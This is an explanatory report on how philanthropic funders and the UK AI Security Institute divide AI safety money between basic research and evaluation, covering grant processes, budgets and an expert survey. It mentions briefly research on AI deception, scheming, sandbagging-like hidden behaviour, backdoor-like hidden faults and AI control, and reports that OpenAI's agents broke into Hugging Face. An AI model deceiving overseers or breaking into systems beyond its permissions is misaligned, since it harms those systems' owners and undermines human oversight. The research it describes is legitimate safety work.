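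Funding an approach that will probably fail can still be a good use of money if it might work where today's methods don't. Suppose, for illustration, that today's methods have a 60% chance of working on much more capable systems. Adding a second approach with only a 10% chance, independent of the first, raises the chance that at least one works to 64%. A third approach with a 50% chance would add nothing if it worked only where today's methods also work. A funder who ranks projects by their individual chances of success would still pick the third approach over the second.

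This argument supports unusual research, which is not always basic research. A theoretical project that shares all the assumptions of existing methods would fail along with them. The argument supports evaluation too, because someone has to discover that today's methods are failing while there is still time to switch. The position suits OpenAI, which can pay outsiders to explore alternatives while it continues to scale the dominant methods itself.

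### The dispute over benchmark grants

Critics also object that some evaluation grants fund tests that can speed up capability research. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, systems built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps. It wanted to know how close agents were to doing the difficult, open-ended work found in most professions, which almost no existing benchmark was designed to measure. Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra (2023) acknowledged the risk at the time in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities*, writing that a shared scientific understanding of language models would have large benefits but could also accelerate progress, for example by demonstrating commercial uses.

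In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, the pseudonymous critic defun (2024) objected to two of the grants that followed. Open Philanthropy had recommended $1,045,620 for Princeton University, where Karthik Narasimhan would lead work on a software-engineering benchmark. It had also recommended $547,452 for Carnegie Mellon University, where Graham Neubig would lead work on a benchmark of web-based office tasks. Both professors were also developing agents. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main project was an open-source agent for writing software. One commenter claimed that the money was directly funding that agent, but the grant description mentions only the benchmark.

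The grants could still have helped capability research. Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy had said at a webinar that researchers often need to build a capable agent to show what existing models can do, although he expected most of the effort to go into measurement. A public benchmark also gives other developers a target. SWE-bench Verified, which measures programming ability, readily became one, and AI companies advertised their scores on it.

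The best defence of the grants starts from their purpose. According to *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*, the funder wanted benchmarks that would help researchers with very different starting points agree on whether extreme capabilities and risks were plausible in the near term. People who build agents are well placed to design demanding tests for them. In a reply to defun, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that a funder can reasonably pay for the useful part of a person's work even if other parts are harmful, and that it is unusually easy to tell whether someone has delivered a good benchmark. He also expected developers to find comparable targets anyway, so these benchmarks would mostly replace others. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants because he suspected that most such projects turn out to be underwhelming.

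The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without the money, and neither produced evidence for its view. Keeping the test problems secret would have removed much of the risk, but sceptical experts have less reason to trust a benchmark they can't inspect. Basic safety research can carry the same risk. Resolution, for example, plans to review its results for dual use before publishing them openly.

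### How 53 experts ranked the research

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers where extra money would do the most good. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the results. Of 515 researchers who received invitations, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025, and roughly half of those who gave their background were academics. They chose categories that matched their expertise and rated the research areas within them from 1 to 5 on two scales:

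- Importance meant that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability meant that an extra $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to score each area's "promise". They ranked 76 of the 105 areas on their list, because the other 29 received too few ratings.

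| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 14–15 |
| Theoretical foundations for evaluation | 24 | 4.07 | 3.81 | 15–16 |
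| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 68 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 3 |

O'Brien and colleagues counted six of the top ten areas as work on improving tests for dangerous capabilities. The two areas closest to evaluation science, methodology and theoretical foundations, ranked lower, at 14th and 24th. But many more people rated them, and the raters agreed unusually closely about methodology, so the methodology result is among the more reliable.

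Theory does better on the separate scores than in the ranks. Respondents considered debate almost as important as evaluation methodology, and they rated eliciting latent knowledge slightly higher. Both areas ranked lower because respondents were less confident that $10 million would achieve much in two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition disadvantages slow or expensive research. Asking for measurable progress probably also favors evaluation, because it produces measurements. The survey closed before the recent advances in AI mathematics that Resolution is relying on, so theorists might now rate their field as more tractable.

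Deep-learning theory also scored poorly on importance, which counts against Resolution because learning theory is one of its main bets. But only three people rated that area's importance. Results at the top of the ranking are just as fragile. If one of the three raters had given the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests one point less for importance, that area would have dropped from second to fifth. Any comparison between areas is also questionable because people mostly rated fields they knew, and evaluators may be more optimistic about evaluation than theorists are about theory.

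The survey is reasonable evidence that a funder with a few million dollars to spend quickly should consider evaluation. It is much weaker evidence about how to divide the field's whole budget, because O'Brien and colleagues asked only about additional money. Policymakers may still use it for that purpose, since IAPS cited it in its advice on the US government's 2025 plan for AI research.

### What basic research needs from tests

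The best general reply to the crowding-out argument is probably that nobody can show a safety method works without a valid test. Researchers at Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods to correct ten faults in models, including deception and flattery. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's score on a safety benchmark and a perfect score. They also checked the best method with a separate behavioural audit and on a model 4.5 times larger. If the deception benchmark had rewarded models for merely seeming honest, the agents could have produced a method that taught models to seem honest.

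Automating research makes good tests more important, because people will have to judge far more research than they can produce themselves. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) begins its list of possible failures with problems in evaluating the output, which can arise even when the AI systems are not working against people. Resolution hopes that proofs will filter out some of the bad research. But a proof only establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and someone still has to test whether a real model satisfies those assumptions.

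This reply justifies only some of the spending on evaluation. A test of whether an agent can do an accountant's work won't reveal whether a new training method reduces deception. Most of Open Philanthropy's evaluation grants in 2024 were connected with its call for agent benchmarks, so they need a different defence, namely that people make better decisions when they know what AI systems can do.

The boundary between the two fields is also less clear than the argument requires. The top-ranked area in the IAPS survey was forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow. O'Brien and colleagues group it with evaluation, but its description includes formalising how those abilities emerge, which could equally be basic research. Checking whether interpretability methods are reliable, which ranked 13th, belongs to both fields. Barnes sorted most grants by their names alone, so reading the project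 descriptions could change his totals noticeably.

Evaluation results may also persuade governments to pay for research. Irving recalls that AISI presented its findings to other governments alongside those of outside groups such as METR, and that officials listened more than they would have to the outside groups alone. Officials can listen without funding research, however. Irving thinks the right time to slow AI development has already passed, and years of test results have not brought about the slowdown he wants.

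AISI's history is more encouraging. It is best known for testing models, but it also set up the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains that it did so because methods that work on today's models may not work on later ones. Several of Resolution's founders came from the team that ran the project. In 2026 Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, which Barnes had criticised under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this its largest AI safety grant. AISI therefore helped to bring about a very large grant for theory, although the founders' reputations may have mattered more than any test result.

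The two fields may now compete more for experienced researchers than for money. Resolution's founders say a shortage of such researchers to start new organisations is limiting how much funders can spend, and admit they may worsen it by recruiting the same people. If they are right, a larger budget for basic research could take staff away from evaluation even if funders do not cut the evaluation budget.

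## How philanthropic funders divide their grants

Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the two philanthropic funders that have explained their methods most fully, decide one grant at a time. Neither appears to start from a fixed share for basic research or evaluation. The split that critics argue about comes from adding up the grants afterwards, and it depends a good deal on who had time to read the proposals.

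### A grant at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, tries to spend each additional dollar where it will do the most good. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that money should move between funds until an extra dollar would achieve as much in one as in another. Berger now wants staff to rely on this rule a little less. Many of the best past grants went to organisations that staff first had to help create, and nobody can compare such a grant with its alternatives until the organisation exists.

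Most grants begin with the staff's own search, but others come through open calls. Open Philanthropy's technical safety call of early 2025 shows the usual steps. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest and could expect a reply within two weeks. If the idea looked promising, staff invited a full proposal with research plans, a timeline and a budget, preferably within six weeks. Small grants then needed little more than a short video call, while large ones needed further discussion. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the proposal, so the whole process could take around four months.

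A staff member investigates the proposal and writes the case for it. For large or complicated grants, senior staff may first register "strong interest", meaning the grant is likely to go ahead. Coefficient Giving sometimes skips that stage for renewals and applications from open calls, which can go straight to conditional approval. Legal checks come last. An older description of the process by Open Philanthropy said that it generally did not pay grants itself. It recommended them to a partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give, and the partner made the final decision.

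Under the guidelines in Open Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, a programme officer could make up to 40% of their grants without persuading senior staff, provided senior staff could easily imagine supporting the grant if they knew more. Up to another 10% could be "discretionary" grants, which needed only basic checks. An officer who thought other people underrated interpretability could therefore fund a fair amount of it without persuading them.

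In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave those officers even more control over decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and it has cut other steps that caused delay. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after first speaking with the recipient. The $160 million grant to Resolution took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Saving a few months matters to a new organisation that is hiring. The change probably also makes the split between kinds of work depend more on what a few specialists find convincing.

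### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, delegates his grant decisions to a group of recommenders he appoints. They read the applications and give numerical estimates of how much good a grant to each applicant would do. Software turns these estimates into proposed grants. The fund calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process".

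Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant showing the value of each additional dollar. The curve falls as the applicant receives more and reaches zero where further money would be useless. The recommender can also bend it, for example when an applicant has excellent uses for its first $200,000 and mediocre ones after that. Only relative values matter, so doubling every number has no effect.

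The software then hands out the budget in steps of $1,000. At each step, one recommender gives the money to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves, given what the applicant has already received from everyone. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine who directs the next $1,000.

For example, suppose that two recommenders, Ana and Ben, split $600,000 equally and take turns allocating it in steps of $100,000. Ana sees no value in funding a training programme, and Ben sees none in funding a theory group. Their other values per dollar are as follows.

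| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, theory group | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ana, evaluation lab | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben, evaluation lab | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben, training programme | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Ana first funds the theory group (10) and Ben funds the evaluation lab (9). Ana then funds the theory group again (8). Ben chooses the training programme (7), because a second $100,000 for the lab is worth only 6 to him. On the last two turns, Ana funds the theory group a third time (6, against 5 for the lab) and Ben funds the lab again (6, against 5 for more training). The theory group ends up with $300,000, the lab with $200,000 and the training programme with $100,000.

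The theory group receives the most even though Ben thinks it worthless. If the software had instead averaged Ana's and Ben's values and funded the highest averages, the lab would have received $300,000 and the theory group $200,000. The same opinions can therefore lead to more money for either basic research or evaluation, depending on the rule for combining them.

The real process uses some averaging too. In the 2025 round, a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender" acted on the average of all the recommenders' curves. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in the round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Twelve people directed the rest, in three groups called the Main, Fairness and Freedom tracks, and Tallinn could make final adjustments.

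The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest non-profits, received a recommendation of $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the three Freedom recommenders and nothing from the average. FAR.AI received a recommendation of $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the average, suggesting wide but milder support.

The choice of recommenders affected the division of grants more than the fund's plan for the tracks did. The fund had expected the Freedom recommenders to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million because recommenders funded applications outside their own track. If two or three of those recommenders had favored evaluation science, its share could have changed a lot without anyone deciding that it should.

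One weakness is that applicants gain by having large plans. Suppose a recommender values an applicant's first dollar at 10 and thinks the applicant could use $200,000. If the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at that amount, the next dollar is worth 5 once the applicant has $100,000. If the applicant persuades the recommender that it could use $1 million, that same dollar is worth 9. A careful recommender can correct for this by using a curve instead of a straight line, but one who doesn't will tend to favour a laboratory with a large computing bill over two mathematicians.

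The S-process can also show where additional money would go, which a list of grants cannot. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated distributing an extra $15 million. METR would have received $1.21 million (8%), more than any other organisation on the list, although it had received less than 2% of the original round. The grants alone therefore understate the recommenders' interest in funding evaluation, or at least in METR's evaluation work.

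These sums are recommendations, and about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million was conditional on the recipient first raising matching donations from outside. Nearly all of the grants were for general support. A recipient that does both basic research and evaluation can divide such a grant as it likes, so even a complete list of payments would not show how much went to each.

### Barnes's count

The complaint that evaluation crowds out basic research is based on figures that Barnes compiled in a few hours in October 2024. He downloaded Open Philanthropy's public list of grants, kept those filed under risks from advanced AI, set aside the policy grants, and sorted the rest by research area.

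One analyst found $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024 so far. About $19 million of that, or 68%, went to evaluation and benchmarking. Funding for everything else he counted as technical, including interpretability, forecasting and some fieldbuilding, had fallen steeply.

| Year | Technical grants other than evaluation, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 62.1 |
| 2023 | 43.4 |
| 2024 (projected) | 10.8 |

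The 2024 figure is a projection for the full year. Subtracting 68% from $28 million leaves about $9 million for ten months, and scaling that to twelve months gives roughly the $10.8 million in his count. One large grant in November or December would have made the projection too low.

Most of the evaluation grants came from the call for agent benchmarks. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy said it had spent roughly $25 million on such benchmarks. It said the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics.

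A single call for proposals could dominate the year's grantmaking because Open Philanthropy was funding little else. Ajeya Cotra, who had run the technical portfolio, decided during 2024 to focus on tracking AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy failed to find an experienced outside successor, and Peter Favaloro, already on the staff, took over late that year. Open Philanthropy attributed its slow spending to difficulty in hiring and disappointment with what its earlier technical grants had achieved.

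The 68% therefore seems to reflect Open Philanthropy's decision to run that call rather than a considered judgement that evaluation deserved two thirds of the money. Open Philanthropy made that decision when it had lost some confidence in the alternatives.

### Four totals for one year

Coefficient Giving has since reported that it committed $168 million in 2024 across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, six times what Barnes found. The figures are compatible, mostly because they cover different things.

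| Total for 2024 | What it covers | Evaluation or agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| $28 million (Barnes) | Technical grants in the public database, to October | 68% |
| About $50 million (Open Philanthropy's review of 2024) | Technical research projects, full year | About 50% |
| $46 million (Coefficient's 2025 letter) | Technical safety giving, full year | About 54% |
| $168 million (Coefficient's 2026 account) | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, full year | About 15% |

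Each of the last three shares is the $25 million for agent benchmarks divided by the corresponding total. They are minimums for evaluation as a whole, because the totals may include other evaluation grants.

Most of the gap comes from wider categories, since security and fieldbuilding make up around $120 million of the $168 million. Barnes included some fieldbuilding, but his filter would have missed grants that Open Philanthropy filed under its separate "capacity building" programme.

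That leaves a gap of around $20 million between Barnes's total and the full-year figures for technical work. Two more months at the same pace would have added $5 million to $6 million. Grants missing from the database probably account for much of the rest. Open Philanthropy generally left out money it directed for donors other than Good Ventures, and those donors supplied about 15% of what it raised or directed in 2024 across all causes. Barnes also acknowledged that he may have put some technical grants in the wrong group.

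The fall in other technical work is smaller with the fuller figures. Subtracting $25 million for agent benchmarks from about $50 million leaves $25 million, more than twice Barnes's projection. Compared with his $62.1 million for 2022, the fall would be about 60% instead of 83%. Even that comparison is uncertain, because his 2022 figure comes from the same incomplete database. A large fall still seems very likely, and Open Philanthropy concluded that it had spent too slowly and was "now playing catchup".

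### What the 2025 call was for, and what it funded

Open Philanthropy's technical safety call of early 2025 had a planned budget of about $40 million over five months. Only three of its 21 research areas had evaluations or benchmarks in their names: tests of systems for controlling AI, tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, and benchmarks for interpretability methods. A few others were similar to evaluation work, such as implanting a hidden fault in a model to see whether standard safety training removes it. Open Philanthropy covered capability tests in a separate call.

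Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 research areas as favourites. Half of these were about attacking models to expose their failures or making them harder to attack. It set a high bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on AI risk, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A year later, its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, whose purpose is close to the last of these. The funder may have changed its view of such work, or it may have been waiting for a team it trusted.

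Spending then far exceeded the plan. Technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, and Coefficient Giving attributes the increase partly to the call. It doesn't report how much of the $157 million came through the call or how the total was divided among research areas. The list of 21 areas shows what the funder hoped to receive, so it is weaker evidence of how the money was divided than a list of funded projects would be.

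Evaluation's share of technical giving probably fell that year, because the funder's main effort went into a call for proposals mostly on other topics. To remain half of the total, evaluation grants would have had to grow from about $25 million to almost $80 million in a year. The separate call for capability tests makes that conceivable.

### The large grants of 2026

On the wider measure that gives $168 million for 2024, Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, so the organisation's forecasts can go out of date within months. AI safety is also taking a large part of Coefficient's overall budget, which was on track to reach $2 billion for the year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's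 CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

Coefficient has described four of the year's AI grants in some detail.

| Recipient | Commitment | Period | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Not stated | Basic safety research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years | Basic safety research, research on safeguards, some evaluation |
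| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | Evaluation science, testing, economic research |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to start | Not stated | Fieldbuilding for basic research |

Resolution and Tsimerman's institute are fairly easy to classify. Resolution focuses mainly on theory. Its grant has a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, and a conditional part that depends on hiring and computing needs. Tsimerman, who holds the Fields Medal in mathematics, is setting up his institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

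Redwood is harder to classify. It is known for research on AI control, which looks for ways to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Much of that work concerns monitoring, so it could count as research on deployment safeguards. It also involves testing, because researchers have to let a model attack the safeguards to see whether they hold. When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate. Smith reports that Redwood had already received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Coefficient doesn't say whether the new sum includes any of that.

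Of the four, Epoch AI most clearly does measurement. It plans to roughly triple its capacity and expand its benchmarks and data work. But it will also add programmes on the economics of AI, which would not count as evaluation science.

The four commitments total about $308 million. Epoch's share is 22%, which overestimates the share for evaluation if much of Epoch's work is economic research and underestimates it if much of Redwood's work counts as evaluation. Including all of Redwood's funding would raise the share to 45%, which is surely too high but still below the half or two thirds that evaluation received in 2024.

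Evaluation's share of funding may have fallen even though the amount did not. Epoch's grant averages nearly $23 million a year over three years, almost as much as Open Philanthropy spent on all its agent benchmarks in 2024. If other evaluators also received renewals, their funding has grown, but funding for basic research has grown faster. Barnes's 2024 complaint would then no longer apply to the funder he criticized.

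That conclusion is tentative because Coefficient chose which grants to describe, and the four it described make up less than a third of what it expects to commit this year. The rest could be divided very differently. A funder announcing its most ambitious grants is also likely to mention a new institute before a dozen renewals for testing groups.

### Other funders

Figures for the rest of philanthropy are much rougher. Most of those below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin* of August 2026. Its staff numbers are best guesses, and its "est." label marks sums estimated from partial information.

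| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million | Staff on AI safety | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Over 60 | 350 (est.) | 13 | Grants it advises donors to make, plus its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 (est.) | 2 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 (from a job advertisement) | 8 | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
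| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 (est.) | 8 | Mostly general support |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 (est.) | 2 | Academic research |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 2 | Four S-process rounds a year |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 (est.) | 1 | Public proposals, with independent regrantors |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 (est.) | 1 | Fast grants to new projects and individuals |
| AI Safety Fund | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Outside safety research |

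The bulletin also puts AISTOF, a multi-donor fund for urgent gaps, at about $10 million a year, which is the average it has raised, and how much it has paid out is unknown. Another $3 million or so comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects.

The OpenAI Foundation could change the balance more than any other newcomer. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the foundation's "AI resilience" team. The bulletin's $250 million figure is a guess based on $130 million in grants that the foundation has announced and its plan to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Two of the team's four areas, biosecurity and cybersecurity, are about protecting society from threats that AI makes possible. If they receive most of the money, the foundation will mainly fund safeguards, which barely appear in the dispute over evaluation and basic research.

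Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, put $10 million into foundational research on AI safety in 2025, through 27 grants averaging about $370,000. Its wider AI programme is mostly about beneficial uses of AI and faster progress in the field, so its total AI budget would overstate its safety spending.

The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports, was one of FAR.AI's principal backers in 2025, alongside Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the combined money would help FAR.AI grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold more events. Each funder can describe its contribution as safety research, and an outsider cannot easily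 tell which of them paid for the fellows. Some outside partners also fund research through government, as in UK AISI's £27 million Alignment Project.

### Money, grantmakers and researchers

Before the 2025 call, Peter Favaloro replied to a critic who thought that Open Philanthropy gave technical safety surprisingly little support. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held spending back too much, and that the organisation had struggled to hire people with the technical background for the job. But when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for money. Many arguments about the split assume instead that a funder has a fixed sum to divide.

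A shortage of grantmakers could favour evaluation because benchmarks, as Owen Cotton-Barratt argued, are relatively easy to judge. Deciding whether a theorem about debate is worth $2 million takes someone who understands debate. This might help to explain why benchmarks received so much funding in 2024, although there is no direct evidence that Open Philanthropy chose them for this reason.

FAR.AI faced a similar shortage when it distributed money from other funders. It explained in *Grantmaking* that it had $12 million from Open Philanthropy for academics and independent researchers, but "limited evaluation capacity" (for assessing proposals, not AI systems) meant it could consider only people nominated by experts with a strong record. This excluded researchers whom those experts didn't know, whatever kind of work they did.

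By 2026 Coefficient Giving had far more money but still described staff time as the main limit on its work. One way around that limit is to make larger grants, which let the same staff commit more money. Coefficient's technical grants in 2025, of which there were about 200, averaged less than $800,000. At that size, it would need well over 1,200 grants to commit $1 billion. A $70 million grant to Redwood commits as much money as 90 average grants. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks have come in 2026.

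Large grants also affect the split, because they can only go to work that can use a lot of money. Until recently that seemed to exclude theory, since mathematicians cost little to employ by the standards of AI research. Resolution overcame this by planning to spend heavily on computing and to pay well above the usual non-profit salaries. Small projects, such as studies of the statistics of benchmark scores, may be at a greater disadvantage, because they take up a grantmaker's time but can use little money.

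Some newer funders appear to be even more thinly staffed. If the bulletin's guesses are right, the OpenAI Foundation expects to give away $125 million per person working on AI safety. The figure is about $14 million at Coefficient and under $4 million at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The comparison with the Survival and Flourishing Fund is a little unfair, because its recommenders do much of the reading and may not be counted as staff.

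Grantmakers can speed up their own work more easily than they can find researchers. Resolution has a signed grant, but $52 million of it depends partly on how well it can hire. Coefficient Giving reported in early 2026 that it was competing with AI companies for some of its own recruits, who could earn millions of dollars a year there. Berger told Smith that government safety institutes had also struggled to keep staff. Higher salaries help, and Coefficient now encourages its grantees to budget for them, but some of the recruits will come from other safety organisations.

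Coefficient is also trying to increase the number of organisations. Its Project Tailwind looks for people who might found ambitious safety projects, particularly staff at the leading AI companies. At the start, this takes much more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than renewing a grant. Berger expects the effort to be worthwhile later, when the new organisations can absorb large sums.

Additional funding would still be useful. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders had uses for another $15 million in 2025, and Berger wrote in 2026 that funding fell well short of the opportunities across Coefficient's causes. A few years earlier, though, in an S-process round that gave away $9.6 million, one recommender thought that anyone in the group would have returned a substantial part of the money if they had controlled all of it, because too few proposals were good enough.

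The shortage of people may become the tighter limit if the expected new donors arrive. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public, and Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that this would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger put the resulting gifts at around $40 billion a year, if donors spend as fast as Ransohoff assumed. One percent of that would be $400 million, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in all of 2025, when its grantmakers were already short of time.

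## How the British government divides its AI money

The British Treasury sets a budget for each department years ahead, and the department divides it among its organisations. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, approves grants one by one and can add up the division afterwards. British spending is unusually easy to follow because AISI has its own line in the published plans. Readers can track the institute's budget from year to year, but not how much of it pays for running tests, improving methods or funding outside research.

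### From the Treasury to AISI

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its money comes out of the department's settlement with the Treasury. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the 2025 review gave DSIT £2 billion to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and £240 million of that was for AISI. The £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, as Highways Magazine reported. (British financial years run from April to March.)

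In October 2025, DSIT (2025) divided the settlement into planned annual R&D budgets for each organisation. AISI had £66 million for 2025/26 and would get £60 million in each of the next four years, which DSIT expected to maintain AISI's current operations. AISI is the only organisation in the plan whose budget stays the same in all four years. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, rises from £220 million to £400 million over the same period. If inflation runs at 2% a year, AISI's £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices.

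Parliament approves the money each year by voting on a few large totals for the whole department. The total that includes R&D was £15.2 billion for 2026/27. In the memorandum explaining this vote, DSIT (2026) lists AISI's £60 million as background information and notes that the R&D figures are not a firm spending commitment. The £60 million is £9 million (13%) less than AISI's final budget for 2025/26, which must therefore have been £69 million, about £3 million more than in the October plans.

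DSIT can still move funding during the year from programmes that underspend or underperform to others. Some budgets have more protection. The Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, has £49.8 million for investments in 2026/27, and DSIT needs the Treasury's permission to use any savings from that sum elsewhere. AISI's budget does not have this protection.

AISI's actual spending is harder to find than its £69 million budget. DSIT's annual report for 2025/26 (DSIT, 2026) breaks down £15.5 billion of expenditure by broad budget area and outside organisation. AISI is neither, so the breakdown has no separate figure for it. ARIA does have a figure. It spent £152 million of a planned £184 million, or 17% less than planned. If AISI had underspent by the same proportion, it would have spent about £57 million, though there's no particular reason to think it did.

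### How AISI compares with other budgets

AISI gets £240 million, which is 12% of the money for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The table compares this amount with the plan's budget and four others for roughly the same years. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the country's main public research funder.

| Planned budget, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £ million | AISI's £240 million as a percentage of it |
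|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunities Action Plan (includes AISI) | 2,000 | 12% |
| UKRI, AI only | 1,600 | 15% |
| ARIA, all subjects | 1,220 | 20% |
| National Measurement System | 558 | 43% |
| Sovereign AI Unit (includes investments) | Up to 500 | At least 48% |

The National Measurement System, which maintains Britain's standards for quantities such as time and mass, gets more than twice as much money as AISI. Its budget grows from £131 million to £145 million a year. A government that spends this much on physical measurement could probably afford more evaluation science if ministers wanted it.

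However, AISI's 12% is a poor estimate of the share that goes to evaluation. UKRI might fund a university statistician who studies errors in benchmark scores, which would put some evaluation science in the £1.6 billion. AISI also pays for basic safety research, so some of its own budget doesn't go to evaluation.

The figures give some support to the complaint that evaluation lags behind deployment. DSIT reports that the share of British businesses using AI rose from 16% in January 2025 to 25% in January 2026. AISI's budget fell a few months later. But AISI mainly studies the most advanced models and doesn't check how an accountancy firm uses them, so a larger budget would not necessarily have helped the firm's clients.

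### What AISI does with its budget

DSIT's budget lines don't divide AISI's money between testing, methods research and grants, but the department does list the institute's achievements. By the end of 2025/26, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, published a report on trends in their capabilities and grown to over 100 technical staff. It had also built Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which researchers in other countries also use.

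AISI's testing of 30 models is mostly a service, although AISI may have had to invent some of the tests. Inspect is closer to evaluation science, because shared software makes results easier to reproduce and compare, but it doesn't establish whether a test measures the right thing. The Royal Statistical Society wanted AISI to have a methods unit for questions like that, and the budget doesn't show whether AISI has built one.

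Judging by staff numbers, technical salaries probably take up less than half of the money. Assuming each person costs £200,000 a year, including overheads, 100 technical staff would cost £20 million, or 29% of the final 2025/26 budget, and 150 would cost £30 million, which is still less than half. The rest would have to cover other staff, computing, contractors and grants.

DSIT's memorandum counts all of AISI's £60 million as R&D spending "under the Frascati definition", the OECD standard that excludes routine testing. DSIT may reason that each generation of models needs new methods, but the R&D figures probably include some repeat runs of established tests.

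### The Alignment Project and other grants

AISI's main channel for basic safety research is the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Early backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, UKRI and ARIA. By February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 projects, the total had reached £27 million. Those projects could therefore average at most £450,000 each, and less if AISI kept some of the money for later rounds.

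The £27 million includes private money. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, which is about £5.6 million at an assumed $1.34 to the pound, or a fifth of the total, and other private backers also contributed. Even if the government had paid the remaining £21 million from AISI's budgets for 2025/26 and 2026/27, it would have used only about a sixth of the two budgets combined. Adding the £27 million to the budgets of AISI, UKRI and ARIA would count some of the money twice.

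AISI invited proposals under a research agenda that ranged from complexity theory and game theory to interpretability and benchmark design, and it chose the projects from those proposals. The fund's total therefore probably includes a little evaluation science.

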